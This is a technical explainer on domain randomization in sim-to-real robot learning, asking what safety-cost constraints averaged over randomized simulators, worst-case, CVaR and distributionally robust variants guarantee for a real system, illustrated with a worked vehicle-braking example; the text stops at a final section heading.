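# Domain randomization and safety constraints: what training across many simulators guarantees on a real system

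## What is domain randomization, and what does satisfying a constraint mean?

Domain randomization is a way of training a controller in a computer simulation so that it will also work on a real machine, usually a robot. A physics simulator needs a number for every quantity it models, such as the mass of each link of an arm, the friction of the floor, or the delay between a command and the motor's response. Engineers seldom know these numbers exactly for a particular machine, so they change them at random between training runs instead of using one best guess, and the controller has to work with all of them. The idea is that if the variation is wide enough, the real machine will resemble one of the simulated variants.

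Robots are trained in simulation mostly to save time and avoid damage. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trying actions and receiving scores. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) write in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that this takes hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could take thousands of hours to collect on hardware. Random exploration on hardware can also be dangerous. But every simulator is wrong somewhere, and roboticists call the sum of its errors the reality gap. Friction is a typical source of error, according to Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*. Simulators often underestimate it, so a controller trained in one may send commands too weak to get the robot moving.

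Designers often want a controller to do its job while keeping some harm, such as collisions or falls, below a limit. They can check that limit on as many simulated machines as they like, but none of these exactly matches the real machine, so it is an open question what these checks imply about it.

### Origins and present use

The idea of domain randomization is older than deep learning. According to Muratore and colleagues, Jakobi and others arguably made the first transfer from simulation to a real robot in 1995, by adding random noise to the simulated sensors and actuators. The main difference in recent methods is that they change the simulator's own parameters.

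Modern work on domain randomization began with images. In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a drone to avoid collisions using only rendered pictures of synthetic hallways with random wall textures, lighting and furniture, many of them unrealistic. The drone then flew through two real buildings at Berkeley. In one, it collided 6 times in about 164 metres, while a simpler controller collided 13 times over nearly the same distance. In the other, which had narrower halls, it collided 4 times in about 54 metres, against 7 for the simpler controller. These results are striking for a system trained without photographs, but the drone still averaged a collision every 27 metres in the easier building. Tobin and colleagues used the same method to locate objects on a table. Their detector was accurate to about 1.5 cm on real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated ones.

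Randomizing dynamics, meaning how the machine moves rather than how the world looks, matters more for what follows. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 simulator parameters. On the real arm, their best controller succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A controller trained without randomization failed all 10 of its trials, but it also lacked the memory that the best one had, so this comparison slightly overstates the benefit of randomization. Among controllers without memory, randomization raised the success rate from 0% to 67%.

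By 2025 domain randomization had become routine. *Isaac Lab* (2025) presents a simulation framework for robot learning that supports randomizing both physics and rendering, and calls randomization a critical component of transfer. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the same approach to software agents that call external tools, using noisy text and failing interfaces instead of noisy sensors. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) call domain randomization the de facto tool for crossing the reality gap, but say it offers no safety guarantee at deployment.

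### The constrained decision problem

To see what such a guarantee would have to assert, it helps to write the problem down. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some state s, for a robot perhaps the positions and speeds of its joints. A policy π, which is the controller in mathematical dress, looks at s and chooses an action a, possibly at random. The transition dynamics p(s′ | s, a) then give the probability of each next state s′. Every step also earns a reward r(s, a). The policy's score is its expected discounted reward,

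$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \big],$$

where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, the cost c(s, a), which is never negative. It has its own discounted total C(π), with the same form as J(π), and a budget d:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d.$$

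A separate budget lets designers state directly how much harm they will tolerate. If they subtracted harm from the reward instead, they would have to guess, for example, how much time saved makes up for a collision. In robotics, the reward usually encourages the robot to reach a goal, and the cost records collisions with obstacles (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025, *SPiDR*).

Tangri and Calliess call a policy safe if its expected cost in the real environment stays within the limit, and unsafe otherwise. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "safe" because the limit applies only to the average cost. Suppose a robot can fall at most once per run, each fall costs 1, there is no discounting, and the limit d is 0.1. A policy that falls in one run out of ten then counts as safe, and the run with the fall does not breach the constraint. Discounting also gives later harm less weight. With γ =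 0.99, a fall at step 100 counts for only about 0.37 of a fall at the start. If a cost of 1 arises with probability 0.01 at every step, the expected discounted total is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, so a limit of 1 allows a 1% chance of harm at each step for as long as the robot runs. The meaning of "the constraint holds" in a paper therefore depends on what the cost counts and over what horizon.

All of this is for one set of dynamics. Domain randomization brings in many.

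### Many simulators, one budget

The simulator parameters ξ are the physical quantities (masses, friction coefficients, delays) that define one version of the simulator. Each ξ has its own transition dynamics, so the same policy π can have a different total reward J(π, ξ) and total cost C(π, ξ) in each version. As and colleagues vary only the dynamics and keep the states, actions, rewards and costs the same, so a collision counts the same in every version but may happen more often in some than in others.

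The randomization distribution μ is the probability distribution from which training draws ξ. The randomization range Ξ is the set of values that μ can produce. The two are easily confused because engineers tend to report only the ranges. Peng and colleagues let the mass of each arm link vary from a quarter of its default to four times the default. They drew it on a logarithmic scale, so half of the draws fell below the default mass. If they had drawn uniformly over the same range, only a fifth would have fallen below it. The range would be the same, but the policy would train on a quite different mix of robots, and any average over those robots would change too.

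Training usually draws ξ once at the start of each episode and holds it fixed. Muratore and colleagues report that this is the most common approach but that it has no rigorous theoretical justification; redrawing ξ at every step would greatly increase the variance and require rebuilding the simulation each time. Peng and colleagues mixed the two, fixing masses and damping for the episode while varying sensor noise and the time between actions from step to step. The policy never sees ξ, but if it has memory, it can infer something about ξ from how the machine has responded so far. Theorists study this kind of problem as a latent MDP. Memory was the difference between the 89% and 67% controllers on the real arm.

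Put the budget and the distribution together and the usual problem reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C(\pi,\xi)\big] \le d.$$

In words: find the policy with the highest reward averaged over the randomized simulators, among those whose cost, averaged over the same simulators, stays within the budget. The second half is the averaged constraint. As and colleagues describe it as the natural extension of domain randomization to CMDPs, and it is cheap to use. One draws many values of ξ, simulates them in parallel and takes the mean of the costs, which is why it fits so easily into existing training code. (Robust MDPs, the main rival, replace the average with the worst member of a set.)

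The designers care about a different constraint, C*(π) ≤ d, where C*(π) is the expected cost of the policy on the real system. C* doesn't appear in the training problem. As and colleagues state that the averaged cost may underestimate the true one, both because the simulator is imprecise and because the average runs over many dynamics while the real system has only its own. A toy case helps separate these two causes.

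### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle must stop within 10 metres to avoid overshooting a line. The policy chooses only the approach speed v. The vehicle then brakes at a constant but unknown deceleration ξ and stops after v²/(2ξ) metres. The reward rises with v, and the cost is 1 if the vehicle overshoots the line and 0 otherwise. The budget is d = 0.1, and the randomization distribution μ for ξ is uniform between 4 and 8 m/s². *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) describes uniform sampling from a fixed distribution as the typical static form of domain randomization.

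This example is a CMDP with a single decision, so discounting drops out. The action is v, and the dynamics are the stopping formula. The outcome for any given vehicle is deterministic. At 12 m/s, a vehicle with ξ = 8 always stops after 9 metres, while one with ξ = 6 always needs 12 metres and overshoots. So C(v, ξ) is either 0 or 1, and the averaged constraint requires that at most a tenth of the simulated vehicles overshoot.

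### Where the real system can lie

Whether that share is informative about the real vehicle depends on how the vehicle relates to the simulator. There are four possibilities, and much of the disagreement about the safety of domain randomization comes from people assuming different ones.

The easiest case is a real system whose parameters are common within the training range. If a vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², for example, the policy has had ample practice on similar vehicles.

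A real system can also be rare within the range. Under a uniform distribution every deceleration is equally likely, but vehicles that brake at less than 4.2 m/s² appear in only one training episode out of twenty, so their overshoots have a weight of 5% in the average. Unfavorable combinations become much rarer as the number of parameters grows. If a robot has only three independent parameters, all three fall in their worst tenth once in a thousand episodes, and Peng and colleagues randomized 95. A real robot with a sticky joint, a heavy payload and a slow motor may be well inside every published range even though training almost never simulated a robot like it.

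A system can also lie outside the range but inside the model family, which is the set of dynamics the simulator can express with any parameter values. A vehicle that brakes at 3 m/s² is an example. The stopping formula handles it, but μ never generates it, so it contributes nothing to the average. This happens when someone sets the range wrongly, which Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* is easy to do, since some physical properties are hard to measure and drift with time. It also happens when someone leaves a parameter out of the randomization, because its range then shrinks to a single value. Peng and colleagues tested this deliberately. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 29% (17 trials) when they fixed the time between actions in training, to 48% (27 trials) when they fixed the puck's friction, and to 64% (22 trials) when they fixed the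 link masses. The simulator could express the missing variation in every case. The trial counts are small, but the first drop in particular is too large to put down to luck.

The hardest place for the real system to lie is outside the model family altogether. Suppose the real vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², but only after half a second in which the brakes do nothing. It now travels v/2 + v²/16 metres before stopping. At 12 m/s that makes 15 metres, which the simulator predicts for a deceleration of 4.8. At 4 m/s it makes 3 metres, which the simulator predicts for a deceleration of about 2.7. Some value of ξ fits each speed, but no single value fits them all. The delay is an unmodelled effect, a feature of the real system that no parameter setting reproduces. An engineer who measured the vehicle at 12 m/s and set ξ to 4.8 would expect it to stop from 4 m/s in under 1.7 metres, and would be wrong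 by nearly a factor of two. Widening the interval from 4 to 8 does not fix this, but adding a parameter for the delay does, because it enlarges the model family to include the vehicle. The simulator's builders can therefore move the boundary between this place and the previous one by changing how they write the simulator.

Real machines have many such effects outside the model family. Tobin and colleagues listed gear backlash, wear, fluid dynamics and bodies that bend. Aljalbout and colleagues add the battery, which simulators rarely model. Under heavy load its voltage sags, and the motors deliver less torque than the policy commanded. Sadeghi and Levine's drone flew into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind it, and the training hallways had contained nothing similar. A policy can succeed despite such effects. Peng and colleagues fixed a packet of chips to the underside of the real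 puck, which changed its contact with the table in ways that a few numbers for mass, friction and damping capture poorly. The arm still succeeded 91% of the time.

The distinction between these last two places is now common in the field. *Physical AI* (2026) attributes errors in simulated dynamics to either wrong parameters or a missing mechanism. An engineer cannot tell from the simulator alone which of the four places a given machine occupies, and theorists generally have to assume an answer. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves some of the best-known results on why the method works, assuming that one of the simulators in the randomized set has exactly the real dynamics. Lee's course notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), are slightly less strict, saying that randomization can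 help when the real system falls within, or near, the variations seen in training. Chen and colleagues' assumption is false for the vehicle with the half-second lag, and the interval from 4 to 8 does not determine how close a system must be to count as "near".

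## What does a constraint met on average promise for one real system?

Chen and colleagues assume that one of the randomized simulators matches the real vehicle exactly. Even then, a policy can satisfy the averaged constraint but fail on that vehicle. The braking example can be solved by hand.

### Solving the braking example

At approach speed v, a vehicle stops within 10 metres if v²/(2ξ) ≤ 10, which means ξ ≥ v²/20. Any vehicle with weaker brakes overshoots. Under the uniform distribution from 4 to 8, the share of vehicles that overshoot is

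$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C(v,\xi)\big] = \frac{v^2/20 - 4}{4}$$

for speeds between 8.94 and 12.65 m/s. Below that interval nobody overshoots, and above it everybody does. Since the reward rises with v, the best fixed speed is the one at which this share reaches the budget of 0.1. That happens when v²/20 = 4.4, so v = √88 ≈ 9.38 m/s. Vehicles with ξ below 4.4 overshoot and the others stop.

If every vehicle in the range has to stop, the weakest one, with ξ = 4, limits the speed to v = √80 ≈ 8.94 m/s, which is less than 5% slower.

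A real vehicle with ξ = 4.2 is well inside the range. At 8.94 m/s it stops after 9.52 metres. At 9.38 m/s it needs 10.48 metres, so it overshoots by about half a metre on every approach. Its expected cost at that speed is 1, ten times the budget, even though the policy driving it satisfies the averaged constraint.

### Ten percent of what?

In the braking example, the expected cost is the chance of overshooting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves a similar equality for runs that incur a cost of 1 once, on entering an unsafe state they cannot leave. The expected discounted cost then equals the chance of having failed by a given step, averaged over steps with more weight on the early ones. When harm can happen several times in a run, the expected cost gives only an upper bound. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi,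 Shen and Sui, 2024) notes that the chance of any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. An undiscounted budget of 0.1 unsafe steps per run therefore keeps the share of runs with any harm at 10% or less.

These results concern repeated runs of one system. Under domain randomization, the probability is also taken over the draw of ξ, which is the only source of randomness in the braking example. If a factory built 1,000 vehicles whose decelerations followed μ, about 100 of them would overshoot at 9.38 m/s, and the same ones would do so every time. A customer who receives one vehicle at random has a 10% chance of getting one that always overshoots at that speed and a 90% chance of getting one that never does.

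Over ten approaches, a vehicle that overshot independently in 10% of its runs would have a 65% chance of at least one overshoot, while a random vehicle from the factory has a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of overshooting every time. Both average one overshoot, so they count as equally safe under the averaged constraint.

A policy that picks its speed at random can produce the first pattern. For example, it could approach at 8.94 m/s nine times out of ten and at 20 m/s the tenth time. Every vehicle in the range would then overshoot in 10% of its runs, so each vehicle would meet the budget separately. The mean speed would be 10.05 m/s, which is better than 9.38 m/s, but on the fast runs the vehicles would need between 25 and 50 metres to stop. This is why the example fixes a single speed.

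Most real systems fall between these two patterns. A vehicle on a road with wet patches has its own overshoot rate, perhaps 2% or 60%, and the averaged constraint limits only the mean rate across the fleet. As Tangri and Calliess point out, it cannot certify a policy for a particular environment.

### Three bounds that do follow

The averaged constraint still has consequences for individual simulators and for other fleets, provided that costs are never negative. Without that condition, a simulator with a cost of −5 could pay for one with a cost of 5, and the average would reveal nothing about either. (Wachi and colleagues flag the same condition as important for their own proofs.)

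**How many simulators can be bad.** Let p be the share of simulators, weighted by μ, whose cost is t or more. These simulators alone add at least p·t to the average, and the rest add at least zero. So p·t ≤ d, which gives

$$\Pr_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C(\pi,\xi)\ge t\big] \le \frac{d}{t}.$$

If 100 equally weighted simulators have nonnegative costs that average at most d = 0.1, then by Markov's inequality at most 10 of them can have a cost of 1 or more, and at most 20 can have a cost of 0.5 or more. For a cost of 0.1 or more, the bound is all 100, so it rules nothing out. A better proof could not fix this, because a policy can satisfy the averaged constraint while exceeding the budget of 0.1 in 99 of the 100 simulators. For example, if 99 simulators have a cost of 0.101 and the last has 0.001, the average is exactly 0.1.

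If there are finitely many simulators and their weighted average cost is at most d, then simulator i, with weight μᵢ, has a cost of at most d/μᵢ. This is because μᵢ times its cost is one of the non-negative terms that add up to at most d. For one of 100 equally weighted simulators, the bound is 100d, or 10 when d = 0.1. That bound is useless in the braking example, where no vehicle can cost more than 1. To lower it to 0.1, the designers would have to tighten the averaged budget to 0.001.

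Chen and colleagues prove a similar bound for reward. If some policy falls short of the best achievable reward by at most B in every one of M equally likely simulators, the policy that maximizes average reward falls short by at most M·B in the real one. The factor M appears for the same reason as before, because the average limits only the total shortfall, and all of it could fall in one simulator. The factor matters less in their setting because they can find a policy whose B grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps, so the loss per step shrinks toward zero in long runs. A fixed safety budget doesn't grow with the length of the run, so a cost of 100d exceeds it however long the run is.

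When ξ varies continuously, a single value has no weight and the cap d/μᵢ becomes infinite. Chen and colleagues get around this by assuming that nearby simulators give similar results, and their argument carries over to cost. Suppose that the cost changes by at most L for each unit of distance between simulators. Then every simulator within distance ε of the real one costs at least C* − Lε, where C* is the real cost. If these neighbours have total weight w, the average is at least w(C* − Lε), and so

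$$C^* \le \frac{d}{w} + L\varepsilon.$$

The braking example violates the assumption because the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at ξ = 4.4. The cost of a fall or collision often jumps like this in a single run, though sensor noise and varied starting positions can smooth the expected cost.

**How bad a different fleet can be.** The real systems may follow some distribution ν other than μ. If the density of ν is nowhere more than k times that of μ, then

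$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[C(\pi,\xi)\big] \le k\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C(\pi,\xi)\big] \le kd.$$

Suppose the customers own older vehicles, uniform between 4 and 6 m/s². That density is twice the density of μ, so k = 2 and at most 20% of them overshoot. At 9.38 m/s, exactly 20% do. A fleet uniform between 6 and 8 m/s² has the same k and the same bound, but none of its vehicles overshoots. The bound must hold for every fleet with the same k, so it is tight only for fleets concentrated on the bad vehicles. A fleet made of 5 of the 100 simulators has k = 20 and a bound of 2, which is useless because costs never exceed 1.

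If the whole fleet consists of copies of simulator i, then k = 1/μᵢ, which gives the single-simulator cap. The worst tenth of the simulators is a fleet with k = 10. A designer can limit that fleet's average cost directly by constraining the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

### More randomization can be less safe

Engineers often widen the randomization range as a precaution. Suppose they extend it from 4–8 to 4–12 m/s² to include vehicles with excellent brakes. The new vehicles stop easily, so they lower the share that overshoots at a given speed. That share is now (v²/20 − 4)/8, which reaches 0.1 at v²/20 = 4.8, or v = 9.80 m/s. At that speed, every vehicle between 4.4 and 4.8 m/s² overshoots, though it used to stop.

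| Randomization range (m/s²) | Speed under the averaged constraint | Vehicles that overshoot | Share of the 4–8 fleet that overshoots | Speed if every vehicle must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 9.38 m/s | ξ below 4.4 | 10% | 8.94 m/s |
| 4 to 12 | 9.80 m/s | ξ below 4.8 | 20% | 8.94 m/s |
| 3 to 8 | 8.37 m/s | ξ below 3.5 | none | 7.75 m/s |

The fleet bound predicts the 20%. The original fleet has twice the density of the wider distribution, so its guarantee weakens from d to 2d. More generally, if a share w of the simulators has zero cost, the rest can average d/(1 − w) without breaking the constraint. Randomizing an extra parameter can weaken the guarantee in the same way if many of its values make the task easier. The training curves won't show this, because the average cost stays at 0.1.

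Widening the range toward weaker brakes has the opposite effect. With a range of 3–8, the policy slows to 8.37 m/s and every vehicle in the original fleet stops. If the constraint instead requires every vehicle to stop, adding vehicles with stronger brakes doesn't change the policy's speed, because the vehicle with the weakest brakes still limits it.

### Where the violations land

The averaged constraint limits the total safety cost, but the optimizer determines how that cost is distributed across simulators. The usual way to solve such a problem is to maximize reward minus λ times cost, raising λ until the policy meets the constraint. Wachi and colleagues say constraints on expected cost are popular partly because costs add up over time just as rewards do, so a trainer can combine both into one signal. Because the same λ applies to every simulator, the policy incurs cost wherever an extra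 unit of it adds more than λ to the reward.

A policy that cannot tell vehicles apart drives them all at one speed, so the violations fall on the vehicles which that speed suits worst. A policy with memory can choose a speed for each vehicle. Suppose that the vehicle can tap its brakes early in the approach, measure ξ without losing time, and then choose any speed up to 20 m/s, and that the reward is the speed. A vehicle that obeys the line can drive at √(20ξ), which is 8.94 m/s for ξ = 4 and 12.65 m/s for ξ = 8. Ignoring the line and driving at 20 m/s therefore gains 11.06 for the weakest vehicle and only 7.35 for the strongest, while each violation counts as 1 toward the constraint. The optimizer uses all the allowed violations on the weakest tenth of vehicles, with ξ between 4 and 4.4, and the multiplier λ is about 10.6. These vehicles now take 45 to 50 metres to stop, whereas under the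 memoryless policy they overshot the line by at most a metre.

So the ability to identify the system, which Chen and colleagues find essential for good reward, also lets a policy violate the constraint on some systems while meeting it on others. Optimization favours violations on the systems where meeting the constraint would lose the most reward, and these tend to be the ones with the least margin. In this example the cost signal makes matters worse because it gives a violation of half a metre the same value as one of forty metres.

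Training on reward alone can produce a similar trade between simulators. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, while randomly scaling its friction by 0.1 to 0.9 and its torso mass by 0.5 to 1.5. When tested over the same ranges, the randomized policy earned an average reward of 3,864, compared with 5,659 for a policy trained without randomization. The randomized policy did better at low friction and much worse elsewhere. When they moved the friction range to 0.5–1.5, randomization gave the most robust policy of the methods they compared.

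Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the average objective is responsible, since it lets a policy give up some simulators to do well in others. That can explain which simulators lost out but not the lower average, because a policy that truly maximized average reward over these ranges could not score below an unrandomized policy on the same average. Vinitsky and colleagues concede that optimization difficulties are partly to blame. Their experiment is evidence that training sacrifices some simulators for others and that the choice of range affects which ones. It had no cost budget, so it is not evidence that safety violations follow the same pattern.

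### Constraining each simulator, or the share that fails

Designers who want a statement about one system can impose a worst-case constraint, requiring C(π, ξ) ≤ d for every ξ in the randomization range. Any real system inside the range then meets the budget, however rarely μ generates it. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) makes the typical argument for this, which is that optimizing the average can be unacceptable when safety or regulation demands good performance in environments that carry little weight in the average, and nobody can validate the policy sufficiently beforehand.

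*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) defines a problem in which every task in a family has its own constraint. The agent may violate constraints while it trains in simulators, but not in the real world. Friction and damping can vary continuously, so the family is uncountable and nobody can test every member. A guarantee based on sampled simulators also needs a statistical argument about the simulators that weren't sampled.

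How much speed this constraint sacrifices depends on the worst case in the range. If a cautious engineer extends the range down to 0.5 m/s², the single safe speed drops to 3.16 m/s for every vehicle. In a harder task, there may be no policy that meets the constraint across the whole range. Memory can recover much of the lost speed. A vehicle that can measure its own brakes without any penalty drives at √(20ξ), never overshoots, and averages 10.90 m/s over the original range, which is faster than the 9.38 m/s that the averaged constraint allows a policy without memory. Much of the speed lost to safety in the fixed-speed example is therefore due to not knowing which vehicle one is driving.

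Requiring a constraint to hold only on average leaves more room for reward. In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023), domain randomization over half of the test environments earned 1.14 times the reward of standard safe reinforcement learning. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the standard method did not train on the same range of environments.

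A compromise is to limit the share of simulators that break the budget:

$$\Pr_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C(\pi,\xi) > d\big] \le \delta.$$

In the braking example with δ = 0.1, this gives 9.38 m/s again, because each vehicle's cost is either 0 or 1. With graded costs, the two constraints can accept different policies. With 100 simulators and d = 0.1, a limit of 10 violators rules out the policy with a cost of 0.101 in 99 simulators, which the averaged constraint accepted. But the limit on violators allows any cost in 10 simulators, while the averaged constraint limits their combined cost to 10.

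If the average cost across simulators is at most δ·d, Markov's inequality implies that at most a share δ of them exceed the limit d. For example, an average of at most 0.01 ensures that no more than 10 of 100 simulators exceed 0.1. Limiting the share of violators does not guarantee that the average stays within δ·d. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same one-way relation among the runs of a single system. With a suitable cost for each unsafe step, a constraint on total cost keeps the probability of ever becoming unsafe within T steps below δ. This result is exact without discounting, and with discounting it has an error that shrinks as γ approaches 1. The cost constraint is sufficient but not necessary, so it can exclude policies that meet the probability limit.

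A limit on the share of vehicles that overshoot still applies to the fleet as a whole, not to each vehicle. With δ = 0.1, the vehicle with ξ = 4.2 is in the tenth that may overshoot. Lowering δ to 0.05 reduces the speed to 9.17 m/s, at which this vehicle just stops in time, but one with ξ = 4.1 still overshoots by about 24 centimetres.

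## In what sense is domain randomization distributionally robust?

The averaged constraint and the limit on the share of machines that violate the constraint are both computed as if μ were the true distribution of real machines. Engineers usually choose μ by judgment, so the machines that customers own will follow some other distribution. One remedy is distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which requires the constraint to hold for every distribution in a set around μ.

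### One distribution or a set of them

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) places DRO between two older approaches, stochastic programming and robust optimization. Stochastic programming assigns one probability distribution to the unknown quantities and minimizes the expected loss under it. Robust optimization uses no probabilities and minimizes the loss for the worst value in a set, which can lead to overly conservative decisions because it treats every value in the set alike. In DRO, the designer specifies a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set, and minimizes the expected loss under the worst distribution in it. The survey credits the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

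For a safety budget, the DRO problem reads

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{\nu\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[C(\pi,\xi)\big] \le d,$$

where 𝒰 is the ambiguity set and each ν in it is a possible fleet of real machines. The reward could have an ambiguity set of its own, but in the braking example it depends only on the speed, so only the constraint matters.

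If 𝒰 contains only μ, the supremum is over a single distribution and the problem becomes the averaged constraint. Plain domain randomization is therefore a degenerate case of DRO that protects against no error in μ. At the other extreme, 𝒰 contains every distribution on the randomization range. One of those distributions puts all its weight on the simulator with the highest constraint cost, so the problem becomes the worst-case constraint. Most useful sets lie between these extremes and contain all distributions within some distance of μ, which the designer sets.

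### The worst fleet and the worst fraction

A simple way to limit the distance is to let ν give each simulator at most 1/α times the weight that μ gives it, for some α between 0 and 1. With 100 equally weighted simulators and α = 0.2, no simulator can have more than 5% of the weight in ν. To make the expected cost as high as possible, an adversary would give 5% to the costliest simulator, 5% to the next, and so on until the weight runs out after 20 simulators. The worst fleet therefore consists of the costliest fifth of the simulators, and its expected cost is their average cost.

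That average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[C\big] = \max\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[C] \,:\, \frac{d\nu}{d\mu} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

A short proof covers the continuous case as well. Write w(ξ) for the ratio of ν's density to μ's. It lies between 0 and 1/α, and its average under μ is 1. For any number t,

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[C] = t + \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w\,(C-t)\big] \le t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(C-t)^+\big],$$

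where (C − t)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. The inequality holds because the right side gives the largest possible weight to every simulator above t and no weight to those below. If t is the cost at which the worst fraction α begins, the fleet made of that worst fraction reaches the bound exactly. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, define CVaR as the smallest value of the right side over all t. They also note its two limits. At α = 1 it equals the mean, which gives the averaged constraint, and as α falls to 0 it approaches the maximum, which gives the worst-case constraint.

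In the braking example, if a share p < α of the fleet overshoots, the worst fraction α contains every overshooting vehicle and has an average cost of p/α. With α = 0.2 and a budget of 0.1, p can be at most 0.02. The weakest vehicle that must stop in time then has ξ = 4.08 m/s², so the speed can be at most √81.6 ≈ 9.03 m/s. One of the worst fleets at that speed has ξ uniform between 4 and 4.8 m/s², and exactly a tenth of its vehicles overshoot.

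The averaged constraint also limits this fleet's cost, but only to 5d, or 0.5. Costs are never negative, so CVaR is at most 1/α times the mean, and a designer could get the stronger guarantee by cutting the averaged budget from 0.1 to 0.02. In the braking example, this gives the same speed as the CVaR constraint. With graded costs, the smaller budget can be much stricter than necessary. If the policy's cost is exactly 0.1 in each of 100 simulators, the CVaR is 0.1 at every α, so the policy meets the CVaR constraint but exceeds an averaged budget of 0.02.

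Designers can also choose a set between the two. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) covers a set in which each simulator keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its original weight. The worst expected cost is then (1 − ε) × mean + ε × CVaR. With ε = 0.5 and α = 0.2, every simulator has between half and three times its original weight. At most 3.3% of the original fleet can overshoot, and the speed is 9.09 m/s.

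With any of these sets, the guarantee applies to fleets, not to a single vehicle. A fleet of identical vehicles has infinite density at one point, so it is outside the set for every α above 0. Lowering α shrinks the group of vehicles that can fail, but with many parameters the real vehicle may belong to a very small group. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) makes the related point that under uniform randomization the chance of sampling a simulator close to the real system shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the real vehicle is in the worst thousandth, α has to be about 0.001, and a trainer needs about 1,000 simulations to sample one from that group.

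### Kullback–Leibler balls

Another common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under ν of the logarithm of the density ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\Big[\log \frac{d\nu}{d\mu}(\xi)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is zero when ν = μ, and a KL ball of radius ρ contains every ν whose divergence from μ is at most ρ. The ball limits the average logarithm of the ratio dν/dμ rather than capping the ratio everywhere, so an adversary can multiply the weight of a few simulators many times over if the rest change little.

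To find the worst expected cost in the ball, one can start from a formula of Donsker and Varadhan, which Kuhn and colleagues prove. For any bounded function f,

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu) + \log \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[e^{f}\big].$$

Setting f = C/λ for a positive number λ and multiplying by λ gives an upper bound on the expected cost under any ν in the ball. The best such bound is exact:

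$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_\nu[C] = \inf_{\lambda>0}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho + \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[e^{C/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

This formula is useful in practice because its right side involves only μ. A trainer can draw simulators from μ as usual, average e^{C/λ} over them, and search over the single number λ without constructing the worst fleet. That fleet is typically μ with each simulator's weight multiplied by e^{C/λ} and then rescaled, so higher-cost simulators become more common. When λ is small, the average is hard to estimate because a few high-cost simulators dominate it.

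In the braking example, the adversary can only raise the share that overshoots from p to some larger q. With ρ = 0.1, a share of 1.66% under μ can become 10% within the ball. The designer must therefore keep the share under μ at or below 1.66%, which gives a speed of 9.02 m/s. Kuhn and colleagues report that, in general, limiting the probability of failure over a KL ball is equivalent to setting a stricter limit under μ alone.

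That speed is close to the 9.03 m/s from the CVaR constraint, but the two kinds of set differ. The KL ball of radius log 5 ≈ 1.61 contains every ν whose density ratio is at most 5, and it also contains fleets in which a tenth of the vehicles come from a group that makes up only four billionths of μ. A constraint over this ball makes the policy stop practically every vehicle in the range. Designers who choose the radius by analogy with a density ratio can therefore end up with nearly the worst-case constraint.

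Neither density-ratio sets nor KL balls around μ include distributions that put weight where μ puts none. A density-ratio set only multiplies μ's weights, and zero times any number is still zero. A distribution that puts weight where μ has none has infinite KL divergence from μ, as Kuhn and colleagues note, so no KL ball of finite radius contains it. If μ covers braking rates from 4 to 8 m/s², no fleet in either kind of set includes a vehicle that brakes at 3.5 m/s². Making these sets larger therefore protects against wrong weights within that range, but not against values outside it.

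### Wasserstein balls reach outside the range

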